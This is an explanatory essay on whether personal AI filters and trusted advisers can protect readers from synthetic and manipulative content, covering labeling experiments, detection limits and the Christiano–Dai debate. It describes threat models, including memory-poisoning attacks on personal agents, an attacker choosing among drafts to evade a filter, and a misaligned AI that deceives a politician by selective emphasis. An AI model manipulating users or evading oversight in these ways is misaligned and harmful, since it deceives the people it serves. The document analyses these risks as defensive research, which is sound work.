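# Whether Personal AI Filters and Trusted Advisers Can Protect People from Synthetic Content

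## The question and the terms it needs

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced or substantially altered. Hundreds of millions of people encounter it every day in chat assistants, social media and customer service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a growing share of web pages contain it. Much of it is harmless or useful, but some is made to deceive. Legislators in the European Union, China and California have responded by requiring providers to label what their AI systems produce. Another proposal is for people or groups to protect themselves, either by running their own AI systems to filter out harmful content or by relying on advisers they trust. Researchers disagree about whether this can work.

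Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Generative AI Paradox* that fraud, propaganda and defamation long predate AI, but cost less now that one sender can produce thousands of variants of a message and test which ones work. According to *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), software that looks for copies of known bad messages catches fewer of these variants because they share a meaning but not their wording.

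Suppose a reader receives 200 items a day, such as messages, articles, posts, phone calls and video clips. That is 73,000 a year, far more than she could check, so she asks an AI system to screen them. The system is a personal filter, meaning software that acts for one person or group and blocks, ranks or annotates content before they see it. If she accepts its verdicts without checking them, it is also a trusted adviser, as is a friend or newspaper whose judgement about content she accepts in the same way.

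### Three targets

An instruction such as "keep out the AI junk" conflates three targets. The first is anything made by an AI. The second is low-quality content, which is wrong, empty or repetitive, whoever made it. The third is content that deceives or manipulates the reader. Deceptive content would leave her with a false belief, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent.

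Suppose an AI writes the manual for the reader's new dishwasher and an engineer checks it. A filter that blocks machine-written text would block the manual, and she would lose accurate instructions that she needed. People make a similar mistake without a filter. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people judge a text to be less accurate when it carries an AI label, and earlier work that it reviews found that such labels changed people's evaluations even when the content stayed the same.

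Suppose a man types a well-written email himself, pretending to be her bank. The origin filter passes it because no AI was involved, and a quality filter probably passes it too.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested both cases together. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States news posts whose images were either human-made or AI-generated and whose claims were either true or false. When the AI images carried labels, participants became slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images (84.9% correct with a label, 82.1% without). They also became less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, though this result only just reached statistical significance.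 These effects are small, but their direction matters for a filter because participants were treating an image's origin as a sign of whether the claim was true.

Two earlier experiments, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), could not have shown this. Every image in them was AI-made and misleading, so they did not test labels on honest AI content. The paper distinguishes "process" labels, which describe how an item was made, from "harm" labels, which describe its potential to mislead. Among 7,579 Americans, both kinds reduced belief in the posts. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27.

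The hardest case is an AI-written message that contains only true statements and still misleads. An investment newsletter might correctly report that a company's fund has beaten the market three years running, but leave out the eleven other funds that the company opened at the same time and closed when they lost money. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, calls this pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what they imply. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, offers the most usable definition, which is that a message is misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. Yi's example is a social media post with accurate figures on American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. Readers will infer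 that one president's policies cut poverty and the other's raised it, because the post gives too little weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points, and an automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims false, down from 22.8% without that instruction. Some of the remaining rise may come from those false claims, so the study is good but imperfect evidence of the harm nearly true content can do, as in the newsletter case.

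Better evidence on the size of the problem comes from a study of vaccine stories on Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, which did not involve AI. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged content, such as factual stories about a rare death after a shot, did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. MIT Sloan (2024) explains that the unflagged stories persuaded less per view, but far more people saw them. For the reader with 200 items, any one such story is less dangerous than an outright lie. Across a population, these stories do more harm in total than the lies, so a filter that looks only for false statements misses most of the damage.

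### Four ways to screen an item

**Inspecting the item.** A detector is a program that estimates from an item itself whether an AI made it, usually as a score. Inspection is best suited to identifying machine origin, since the way a generator works may leave traces in its output. It is much less suited to judging intent. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that surface form reveals very little about malice, partly because generators can imitate the style of truthful writing. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined a language model's errors in judging whether texts were deceptive. The model confused deception with low quality, passing coherent lies that had a sincere tone and flagging sincere texts that contained factual or scientific errors.

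**Checking the origin.** The filter looks for evidence of where the item came from. Provenance is a verifiable record of an item's source and later changes, typically metadata that the maker signs cryptographically. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator puts in its output so that a matching detector can recognise it. A low-technology check is to ring the bank back on a number the reader already has. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) caution that valid provenance does not prove content true. It establishes who signed the item, but the reader still has to decide how far to believe the signer. They also expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, in which case "did an AI make this?" will often have no yes-or-no answer.

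**Judging the claims.** The filter compares the statements in an item with evidence it retrieves. *Attacks by Content* recommends this as the main defence for AI agents that read the web on someone's behalf. The filter would catch the fake bank email if it could look up whether the account had really been frozen, but it would pass the newsletter. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) criticizes fact-checkers that approve whatever follows logically from true premises, because human readers draw inferences that don't follow logically. In its example, a couple, John and Marilyn, have a fight and break up. A sentence about the two events would be true but misleading if John had decided to leave before the fight.

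**Predicting the effect on the reader.** The filter estimates what she will believe after reading and compares that with what the evidence supports. This is the only item on the list that deals with the newsletter directly. Yi tested five recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, giving them only a claim and brief context. They could often identify the conclusion readers would draw. They were much worse at identifying how the message misled, especially when it misled by omission, which is unsurprising because the models had not been given the missing fact either. This kind of screening also carries a risk. It works best if the filter knows the reader well, and the ability to predict what will change her mind would also help the filter change it.

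Other evidence cannot be found in any single item. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation* says an analyst should ask whether a message belongs to a coordinated campaign, and lists signs such as synchronised timing, shared infrastructure and the same story spreading across platforms. A platform can observe most of these signs, but a filter that sees only one reader's 200 items a day will mostly miss them.

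### Errors and the threshold

Every filter turns a score into a decision by acting on items that score above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or human-made items that the filter wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of items it should catch that it lets through. Both rates depend on what the filter is meant to catch, so the dishwasher manual is a correct hit for an origin filter and a false positive for a deception filter. The false positive rate also differs from the share of flagged items that were flagged wrongly. That share depends on the base rate as well, which is the proportion of incoming items that the filter should catch.

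*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) studies attacks in which someone plants comments on social media so that personal AI agents store them in long-term memory and later give biased advice. The filter it proposes catches 82.1% of the planted entries, so its false negative rate is 17.9%. It also flags 5.6% of benign comments, which is its false positive rate.

Signal detection theory, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues applied to their human participants, shows what would happen if the designers moved the threshold. Its simplest form assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful items follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

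$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful items caught, $FA$ is the false positive rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this filter, $d'$ is 0.92 + 1.59, or about 2.5. The table below keeps $d'$ fixed and varies the threshold, assuming that 10 of the reader's 200 daily items are deceptive. Only the error rates in the second row were measured. The other figures are calculated from the bell-curve assumption, and the reader's mail may be easier or harder to sort than planted comments.

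| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | Harmless items flagged per day (of 190) | Deceptive items missed per day (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | 38 | 0.5 |
| As reported | 5.6% | 17.9% | 11 | 1.8 |
| High | 1% | 43% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Very high | 0.1% | 72% | 0.2 | 7.2 |

No row has a low rate of both errors. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a filter that separates the two groups better, with a larger $d'$, can reduce both. The best row for the reader depends on how much each error would harm her. A missed fraud may empty her account, while a blocked message may be from the hospital about a test result. She could reasonably set a low threshold for payment requests and a high one for everything from her family, if the filter can distinguish between them.

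### Four views and where they part

- A filter as capable as the attacker's AI can recognise any manipulation the attacker devises (the parity argument, a relative of what AI safety researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption).
- Detection fails as generators improve, because their output eventually differs from honest human work in nothing that a filter can measure.
- Readers should give up inspecting content and rely on sources that have earned their trust, with signed records to confirm who is speaking.
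- Private filters, even good ones, leave everyone in a shared environment where the average reliability of information keeps falling, a decline known as content pollution.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a filter can identify synthetic content. The parity argument depends on there being a difference that a capable filter can find, and pessimists about detection deny that any will remain. But the two sides don't always mean the same kind of difference. A text could be indistinguishable from human writing and still contain a false claim that a filter can check.

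People who accept the same error rates can also disagree about how much harm the errors do at scale. Eleven wrongly flagged items in a day is a nuisance, but the balance of harm and benefit may look different across 73,000 items a year, with real fraud much rarer than 10 in 200.

The case for trusted sources and the case for filters also depend equally on how reliable the adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an AI adviser that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the right answers. With feedback, the figure fell to 21%. A reader with a filter usually gets no such feedback, because she rarely finds out what was in the messages she never saw.

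Whether greater resources put a reader ahead of an attacker depends on what both sides can spend. A richer reader can pay for a stronger filter, but an adaptive attacker, who changes their content in response to the filter they expect, can spend money too. Young and colleagues describe the race between generators and detectors as continual.

The remaining dispute is whether private protection would be enough even if it worked. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines an office worker, Maya. The senders' AI agents draft every message in her inbox, and her own agent rewrites each one in the tone she prefers. Maya may be well protected, but she and her colleagues no longer read the same words. Ferrara worries more about people who have no such agent. As checking grows more expensive, he expects verification to become a privilege and corrections to miss many of the people who saw the original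 falsehood.

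## The case that an equally capable filter can keep up

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want), has made the most detailed case for the parity argument. He came to it while asking whether people could keep their share of influence over the future if some powerful AI systems ended up pursuing goals that nobody intended. He thought manipulation was one of several ways people might lose that influence.

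### Strategy stealing

The term comes from game theory. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so she would win too. Since the players can't both win, the second player has no such strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies the idea to a contest between people and unaligned AI systems, whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. If unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources, people could divide the other 99% among 99 groups, each copying the AI's strategy. By symmetry, they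 would expect to keep 99% of the influence. Christiano wants this influence to be flexible, so that people can decide how to use it once they know what they want in the long run.

He offers this as an assumption and lists ways it could fail, two of which concern persuasion. One, "persuasion as fragility", is that people can be talked into values they would not endorse, much as they can be physically injured, while an AI may have no matching weakness. The other, "asymmetric persuasion", is that some positions are easier to persuade people of than others, which favours whoever holds them. A good filter would help with fragility but less with asymmetry, since a position can be persuasive without any trickery.

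Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026) introduces as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has argued with Christiano about these questions for years. He objects that copying can fail even between two perfectly rational players, and gives a small game as proof. Players A and B compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Each values winning at 3 and a mutual loss at 0. A would be fairly content to see B win and values that at 2, while B values a win by A at 0. A moves first and has three options:

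- press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players;
- pass the button to B, who then has the same three options (if he passes too, a coin toss decides the winner);
- surrender, which gives B the prize.

If the button reaches B, he will press it, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to him, while a coin toss is worth only 1.5. For A, passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. She surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. Both players had the same moves, but B won because ruin was no worse for him than A's victory.

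Strategy stealing works when one side's gain is the other side's loss, but Dai argues that the world is often not like that. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the contest over long-run resources is like that once alignment is solved, with a few exceptions. But he added that copying an opponent may require drastic steps, such as living in a shelter against biological weapons and limiting exposure to outside ideas. Such steps would be a real burden for the reader with 200 items a day. A sender who doesn't mind if nobody can trust messages any more can also make threats that the reader would never want to copy.

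### What the attacker has to know

In 2021 Christiano published a story about AI going wrong in which most people never encountered AI-written manipulation. Dai asked how they avoided it without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and machines. Christiano answered that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him their intended effect, so he could decide whether to read them and how to respond.

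He argued that such systems could keep up because manipulation requires prediction. Suppose an attacker's AI has a set of drafts $D$ and wants the reader to do something, $B$, that she would regret. It sends the draft

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in D} P(B \mid m)$$

which is the one most likely to make her do it. To choose that draft, the attacker must have an estimate of $P(B \mid m^*)$. A defender with the same abilities and the same knowledge of the reader can make the same estimate when the message arrives. If one version of the fake bank email has a 30% chance of making her pay and another has a 10% chance, her filter can work out the 30% too, and can warn her. Christiano's view was that it takes about as much sophistication to recognise a manipulative message as to produce one.

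Many honest messages have a 30% chance of making someone pay, so the argument also requires the filter to predict whether she would be paying for a reason she wouldn't endorse if she understood it. Yi's tests showed that an AI can predict what readers will conclude and still miss how the message misled them.

An attacker can also test messages instead of predicting which will work. He can send a thousand variants to a thousand strangers, see which one brings in money and send that one to the reader. A filter of equal intelligence that has seen none of the results has to judge the message from its text. To keep up, the filter therefore needs equal information as well as equal ability. A filter whose users pool their reports would come closer to this than one that serves a single person.

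Christiano acknowledged that the defender has a further handicap, which he called the "position of the interior". The attacker chooses where to strike, so the defender has to be ready everywhere. Christiano thought the defender's other advantages made up for some of this.

### A judgement and its correction

Dai asked how an AI could measure the harm a message does to someone's thinking. Christiano answered with a simple model. Let $X$ be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, with all the time and information she could want. Nobody can observe $X$. Her AI observes only $X'$, the judgement she reaches in ordinary life, and forms $X''$, its own best guess at $X$. An attacker sends a message $M$ to distort $X'$, hoping to distort $X''$ and therefore what the AI does for her.

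Christiano claimed that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push $X''$ in any direction he can predict. The reason is a standard result in probability. Call the attacker's information $I$. The AI's guess is its expectation of $X$ given $I$, the message and her stated judgement, so

$$E[X'' \mid I] = E\big[\,E[X \mid X', M, I]\,\big|\,I\,\big] = E[X \mid I]$$

The final term doesn't contain $M$, so whatever message the attacker chooses, the AI's guess will on average be the one it would have made anyway.

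Suppose the reader is deciding what share of her savings to put into an investment fund. Her AI estimates that she would choose about 30% after careful thought, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her everyday judgements normally differ from her careful ones by a similar amount, so the AI gives her stated figure and its own initial estimate equal weight. She reads the attacker's newsletter and says she wants to invest 55%. Newsletters like this one raise people's figures by 20 points, and the AI corrects for this by treating her answer as 35%. It then averages 30% and 35% to get 32.5%, so the newsletter's 20-point push has no effect on the final estimate.

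Now suppose that the newsletter still adds 20 points on average, but its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. The AI can't tell how much of her 55% comes from the newsletter, so the weight on her stated figure falls from a half to a sixth, and the best guess is about 31%. The attacker still hasn't moved the AI in his chosen direction, but he has destroyed most of the information in her own judgement. The AI's uncertainty about what she really wants has risen from about 7 points to about 9, close to the 10 it would have had if she had said nothing. Christiano made the related point that the AI would know that reading $M$ had made $X'$ less informative. This result could satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop her from thinking clearly.

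Christiano acknowledged three complications. First, nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that produces $X$. Second, an AI that is supposed to defer to its user can't treat what she says as just another piece of evidence. In the savings example, it would have to decide whether to invest the 55% she asked for or the 31% it thinks she would want. Third, other people's behaviour is also evidence about $X$, so an attacker who knows more about those people than the defender does can still gain an advantage. He guessed that the third was what worried Dai.

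### The best of eight drafts

The savings example assumes that the AI already knows how the newsletter affects people. Christiano also considered an attacker who sends only messages that an honest person might send. The attacker drafts several such messages, works out which one will move the reader furthest towards his conclusion, and sends that one. No single message looks wrong, even though the attacker chose each one to push the reader in the same direction.

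Christiano gave no numbers, so suppose there are eight drafts. An honest sender's message falls among the most persuasive eighth of natural messages 12.5% of the time, by definition. The attacker's message falls there whenever at least one of his eight drafts does:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^8 \approx 0.656$$

The attacker is therefore about 5.25 times as likely as an honest sender to send one such message, and about 4,000 times (5.25⁵) as likely to send five in a row. If manipulation and honesty were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the sender is manipulating her would be about 4,000 to 1 after five messages. If one sender in twenty is a manipulator, the odds are about 210 to 1. If one in 10,000 is, the odds are about 0.4 to 1, so the sender is still more likely to be honest.

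The defender would also be lucky to see five in a row, since this attacker would produce such a streak only 12% of the time. A filter would do better to score exactly how persuasive every message is, even the unremarkable ones, compared with honest messages, and add up the evidence. The attacker can respond by settling for less persuasive messages. The table below assumes that the persuasiveness of natural messages follows a bell curve, that the effects of successive messages add up, and that the filter is given both the curve and the number of drafts.

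| Drafts per message | Average extra push per message (standard deviations) | Messages until the evidence reaches about 4,000 to 1 | Total extra push by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 43 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 13 | 13 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 7 | 10 |

The attacker who chooses between two drafts can have more than twice as much total effect as one who pushes harder before the evidence against him is equally strong, because halving the push cuts the evidence from each message to roughly a quarter. Christiano expected a defender to notice the pattern after a few instances. That holds for an attacker in a hurry, but a patient one could keep going for 43 messages, perhaps a year of friendly correspondence, or divide them among several accounts that the filter doesn't connect.

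This works only if the filter has an accurate estimate of how persuasive honest messages usually are. Suppose a friend who has read a lot about factory farming writes to the reader about it, and his messages change her mind a great deal because the arguments are good. If two thirds of honest messages on this subject would also fall into what the filter takes to be the top eighth, then five in a row are no evidence of manipulation. Christiano conceded that a defender may be unable to tell a suspiciously persuasive message from one that is persuasive because its conclusion is right. An equally capable defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but it sees only the message that was sent, while the attacker saw all the drafts. Christiano thought this problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and the reader and her AI don't,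 or when she has chosen to leave the question to a process that involves other people. Those cases include much of what people write to each other about. The problem also resembles, on a small scale, the statistical limit that pessimists about detection rely on.

### Making manipulation expensive

Christiano told Dai that filtering was a minority of what he had in mind. Much of the protection he imagined would work even if the filter often failed.

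He expects people to control what reaches them. He argued that attackers usually can't force someone to see information, just as they usually can't shoot her, because people spend most of their lives in places where somebody regulates both. He also wouldn't read messages from strangers. He pointed out that it is already impractical to publish an email address and read everything that arrives. He expects the volume of messages to grow and human attention to become more valuable.

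People who want his attention would normally have to post a deposit or accept legal liability for harm he would recognise as harm on reflection. A defender who discovers manipulation only afterwards, or catches only a small share of it, can still make the attacker pay. If a manipulative message earns its sender $5 on average and someone eventually catches 2% of such messages, a deposit of more than $250 makes the attack unprofitable. In general, the deposit must exceed $g/q$, where $g$ is the average gain per message and $q$ is the probability of being caught.

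Honest senders would sometimes lose their deposits too. If an arbiter wrongly penalises one honest message in 1,000, the $250 deposit costs an honest sender an average of 25 cents a message. If the arbiter can't tell honest messages from dishonest ones and penalises 2% of each, that average rises to $5. The scheme can therefore work with an arbiter who misses nearly all dishonest messages, as long as honest ones are rarely penalised. Even with a fair arbiter, the deposit would exclude people who can't spare $250, perhaps including someone with a warning the reader badly needs.

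Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, helps to explain why deposits might work. The puzzle is why anyone would listen to a sender she knows is trying to change her mind. Little reviews five answers from political science and economics:

- the message is easier to send for someone with favourable information;
- the two sides have interests in common;
- the receiver can verify the information;
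- the sender cares about a reputation for honesty or competence;
- the sender can commit in advance to a policy on what to say.

A deposit is an example of the first, because a sender who expects his claim to hold up also expects to get his money back. Christiano also relies on reputation. The filter he proposes would pass what it learned to reputation systems and arbiters, so being caught once would hurt a sender in later dealings. A new account has no reputation to lose, which is one reason to ask strangers for a deposit.

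Christiano expected some people to be safer than others because they were more careful, as with computer security today. He thought those who were easiest to manipulate would in some sense "drop out" of influencing the future during the dangerous period, but he expected many to return later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. In an office or a family, the careful members' defences could also protect the others. A person who lives alone and buys the cheapest filter would have less protection.

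### Conversations about what is right

Christiano asked Dai for a concrete example of an attack, because different attacks call for different responses. If a message makes a false claim or invites a false inference, the AI should explain the error. If it makes a threat, the AI should help the user follow her preferred policy on threats.

Dai had a different attack in mind, in which an attacker tells his AI to talk to Paul in the attacker's name, perhaps for years. The AI is told to maximize the chance that Paul adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and spreads it to his friends, while avoiding anything that Paul's filters would flag. Its messages imitate an ordinary conversation about philosophy, and any false claims they contain are philosophical ones whose errors neither Paul nor his AI can detect. Dai thinks that detecting them would require solving metaphilosophy, the question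 of what kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions about philosophical problems. He asked what sentence the filter would show Paul when one of these messages arrived.

This is a much harder target than the fake bank email, because the reader will eventually learn whether her account was frozen, but nobody can look up whether a moral theory is correct. Honest philosophical conversation is also partly meant to change people's minds in ways they couldn't have predicted. A filter that blocked every message likely to change her moral views would protect her from manipulation, but it would also stop her from learning about morality from other people. Dai worried that people might make the same mistake on a larger scale, making their present errors permanent by asking their AIs to protect them from "value drift" when neither they nor the AIs can tell drift from philosophical progress.

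Christiano replied that he had been thinking about people going about their ordinary business, whereas Dai was describing people trying to answer hard questions together while some of them sabotaged the process. In Christiano's story, people would postpone such questions until after the most rapid period of AI-driven change. Until then, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He wasn't sure they would do this, because they might instead keep arguing about morality on the internet and tell their AIs not to interfere. That possibility concerned him more than whether communities could recover their trust in each other afterwards.

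The postponement narrows his claim considerably. A filter might help people get through a dangerous decade with their money and main commitments intact, even if it couldn't judge their arguments about religion or politics. But people rarely keep their practical decisions separate from those arguments. A reader who gives to charity, votes or chooses a school for her children acts on moral views she has to form from what other people tell her.

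### Filters that shape what people say

Dai then tried to design the filter himself. Paul's AI could model what an uncompromised Wei Dai would naturally say, and treat anything far outside that range as possible evidence that someone had manipulated him and was using him to reach Paul. The model would have to allow for Dai changing his mind.

Dai then imagined changing his mind in a direction the model hadn't predicted. Before he sent Paul a message about it, his own AI would warn him that the message would make Paul's AI more suspicious and more likely to block him, now or later, and ask whether he still wanted to send it. Many people would say something safer instead. If everyone had such filters, Dai argued, the direction of moral and philosophical discussion would depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought.

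He also thought that a society might be unable to correct this. If the models of normal human reasoning are poor and some people try to improve them, the existing filters will flag their proposals as unusual. Other people cannot tell whether the reformers want better models or want to weaken the defences as part of an attack, so the errors may stay in place.

Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, in which the filter would examine the effects of what someone says rather than guess whether the speaker is malicious or compromised. It would object to a message because of the particular error the message was likely to cause, so an honest person with an unexpected view would have nothing to fear from it. He accepted, though, that in a collaborative discussion of moral questions his proposal would look a lot like Dai's. In that setting the filter may have no specific error to identify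 and can observe only that someone's messages keep pushing in a surprising direction, which would also be true of an honest person with a new idea.

A mild version of this can appear with less advanced AI than in Christiano's story. People who write to a large organisation already avoid words they think will send their email to the junk folder. The harm Dai describes would come from filters that respond to a person's opinions, and from people learning which opinions the filters screen out.

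### Whose mistakes the filter copies

Another disagreement between the two men dates from 2019, when Dai argued that an AI which respects its user's wishes will also respect her mistakes, and so will do worse than an AI that pursues its own goal with full competence. If she fails to understand a subtle strategy, for example, she can't approve of copying it. Similarly, a reader may overrule a filter's warning because she finds it far-fetched. Her AI must then either obey her, in which case an attacker only has to deceive her, or start making her decisions for her.

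Christiano replied that Dai had misunderstood the kind of wish he meant, which was something like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" rather than an instruction such as "start a car company". The AI would work out the details using everything that a hostile AI would know about which resources are useful. Dai complained that Christiano seemed to mean narrow wishes when he argued that such an AI was safe and much broader ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano denied this, saying that he meant what users would prefer on reflection, though he agreed that his terms had been confusing. The distinction is important for a filter because an instruction such as "block messages from this address" is easy to obey but also easy to get around, while "keep me from being misled" leaves nearly all of the judgement to the AI.

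A more recent post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), questions whether the capable AI will act in the reader's interest. It imagines a politician whose AI has been right many times, including about an infrastructure bill where ignoring its advice cost $40 million in repairs. In its usual helpful tone, the AI now tells him, falsely, that a long-serving adviser is undermining him. A think tank report and many emails from constituents seem to agree, because AI has influenced those too. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

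The politician has no reason to be more suspicious of this claim than of the many surprising but true ones before it. The post also tentatively suggests that such persuasion often works by selective emphasis, without an explicit lie. A second AI could expose the first, but it would need both the motive and the opportunity, and according to the post it probably wouldn't have either by default. Even if the two AIs argued in front of him, he might dismiss the dispute as an ordinary AI mistake or choose one of them to trust.

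The post deliberately assumes a pessimistic case in which developers can't reliably control their models' goals, so it doesn't refute Christiano, who assumes a loyal defender. It does show how much his argument depends on that assumption. His argument also requires the loyal AI to see the relevant evidence, and a filter that reads only the politician's inbox would have no evidence of who wrote the think tank report. Experiments can separately measure whether today's AI advisers notice manipulation.

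### How hard Christiano thinks the problem is

Christiano thought the problem didn't seem particularly hard in principle, but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with. He compared it to cybersecurity. Engineers know a great deal about building secure systems, but attackers still break into badly maintained ones every day. Similarly, a society might know how to build good filters, deposits and reputation systems but fail to give them to most people in time.

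In an essay from the same year, he was less confident about persuasion than about most other kinds of competition. He hoped AI systems could fight and make money for their owners while people worked out at their own pace what they wanted. Persuasion doesn't fit this division, because people have to talk to each other to think well, and every conversation is a chance to manipulate. He didn't think AI systems that faithfully follow their users' intentions would solve this, and he wasn't sure any clean solution existed. People could agree not to use certain kinds of manipulation, or they could deliberate in separate groups for a long time, though the groups might then find it hard to trust each other when they met again.

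In the discussion of that essay, Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly, which includes being talked into bad ideas and then having their AIs make those ideas permanent. He thought it was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10% through failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Neither based his figures on data. Dai cited people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen and whom he couldn't talk out of it. Christiano saw little evidence in history that societies get permanently stuck in such errors, and worried more about technology that would let people commit themselves irreversibly to a view.

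*Risks from AI persuasion* leans towards Dai on this point. Its preface suggests that the bigger danger may come after researchers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still aren't philosophically competent enough to keep persuasive technology from damaging how they reflect. Dai's 2025 list of problems he wants AI companies and policymakers to understand, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes risks from interactions between humans and AI systems. His 2026 interview with Forethought covered how worried people should be about AI superpersuasion and whether AI systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If wisdom does lag, a filter could predict what a reader will do as well as an attacker can and still be a poor judge of whether she ought to do it.

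## The case that detection fails as generators improve

An attacker who sends only messages that an honest person might send gives a filter very little to detect. Pessimists about detection similarly argue that if an AI writes what a person might have written, no program can tell from the text which of them wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. They concluded in 2023 that even the best possible detector would do only slightly better than guessing against a good enough language model. In the 2025 journal version, they are more cautious and offer the mathematics as insight into how hard reliable detection may become as models advance.

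### Total variation distance

Imagine that each possible text has one probability of coming from a person who writes a message and another of coming from an AI that writes one. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any group of texts:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_{E} \left| P_{AI}(E) - P_{human}(E) \right|$$

where $E$ can be any set of texts at all. Suppose there were only three styles of message. People write 50% of their messages in a chatty style, 30% in a plain one and 20% in a polished one, while an AI writes 20% chatty, 30% plain and 50% polished. The AI produces polished messages 30 percentage points more often than people do, and no other grouping gives a wider gap, so TV is 0.3. If the two sources wrote every text equally often, TV would be 0. If they had no texts in common, it would be 1.

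Whatever method a detector uses, it ends up flagging some set of texts. Its detection rate and false positive rate are the shares of AI and human texts that fall in that set. The gap between them can't exceed TV, because TV is the largest gap for any set. This gives the first limit:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \mathrm{TV}$$

In the example, a detector that flags every polished message catches 50% of the AI's messages and wrongly flags 20% of people's. No detector could make the gap between these two rates larger than 30 points. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that better algorithms and more training data bring a detector closer to this limit but don't increase it. When human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, or 35% here.

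The second limit concerns AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises a detector's performance at all its thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Since the first limit holds at every threshold, the curve must stay below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area under that line is the limit:

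$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. For a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

Now suppose the reader will accept a false positive rate of only 0.5%, because she doesn't want to lose messages from real people. Her filter then catches at most 50.5% of AI-written messages if the TV is 0.5, and at most 10.5% if it is 0.1.

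Those are upper limits, and most detectors would do worse. The last column of the table shows what the best detector would catch under the bell-curve model used earlier to illustrate thresholds.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 0.5% false positives | Detection rate if scores follow bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 90.5% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 50.5% | 11% |
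| 0.1 | 0.595 | 10.5% | 1% |

A detector can get close to the ceiling if the difference between AI and human messages is concentrated in a few texts. If one AI message in ten contained a phrase that no person would write, and the other nine were indistinguishable from human messages, a detector could catch that tenth without any false positives. If every AI message leans slightly towards certain words, the last column is the better guide.

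### Which human writers and which AI

Few researchers dispute the theorem, which follows from ordinary probability theory. They disagree about how small TV is likely to get and how much evidence a detector will have.

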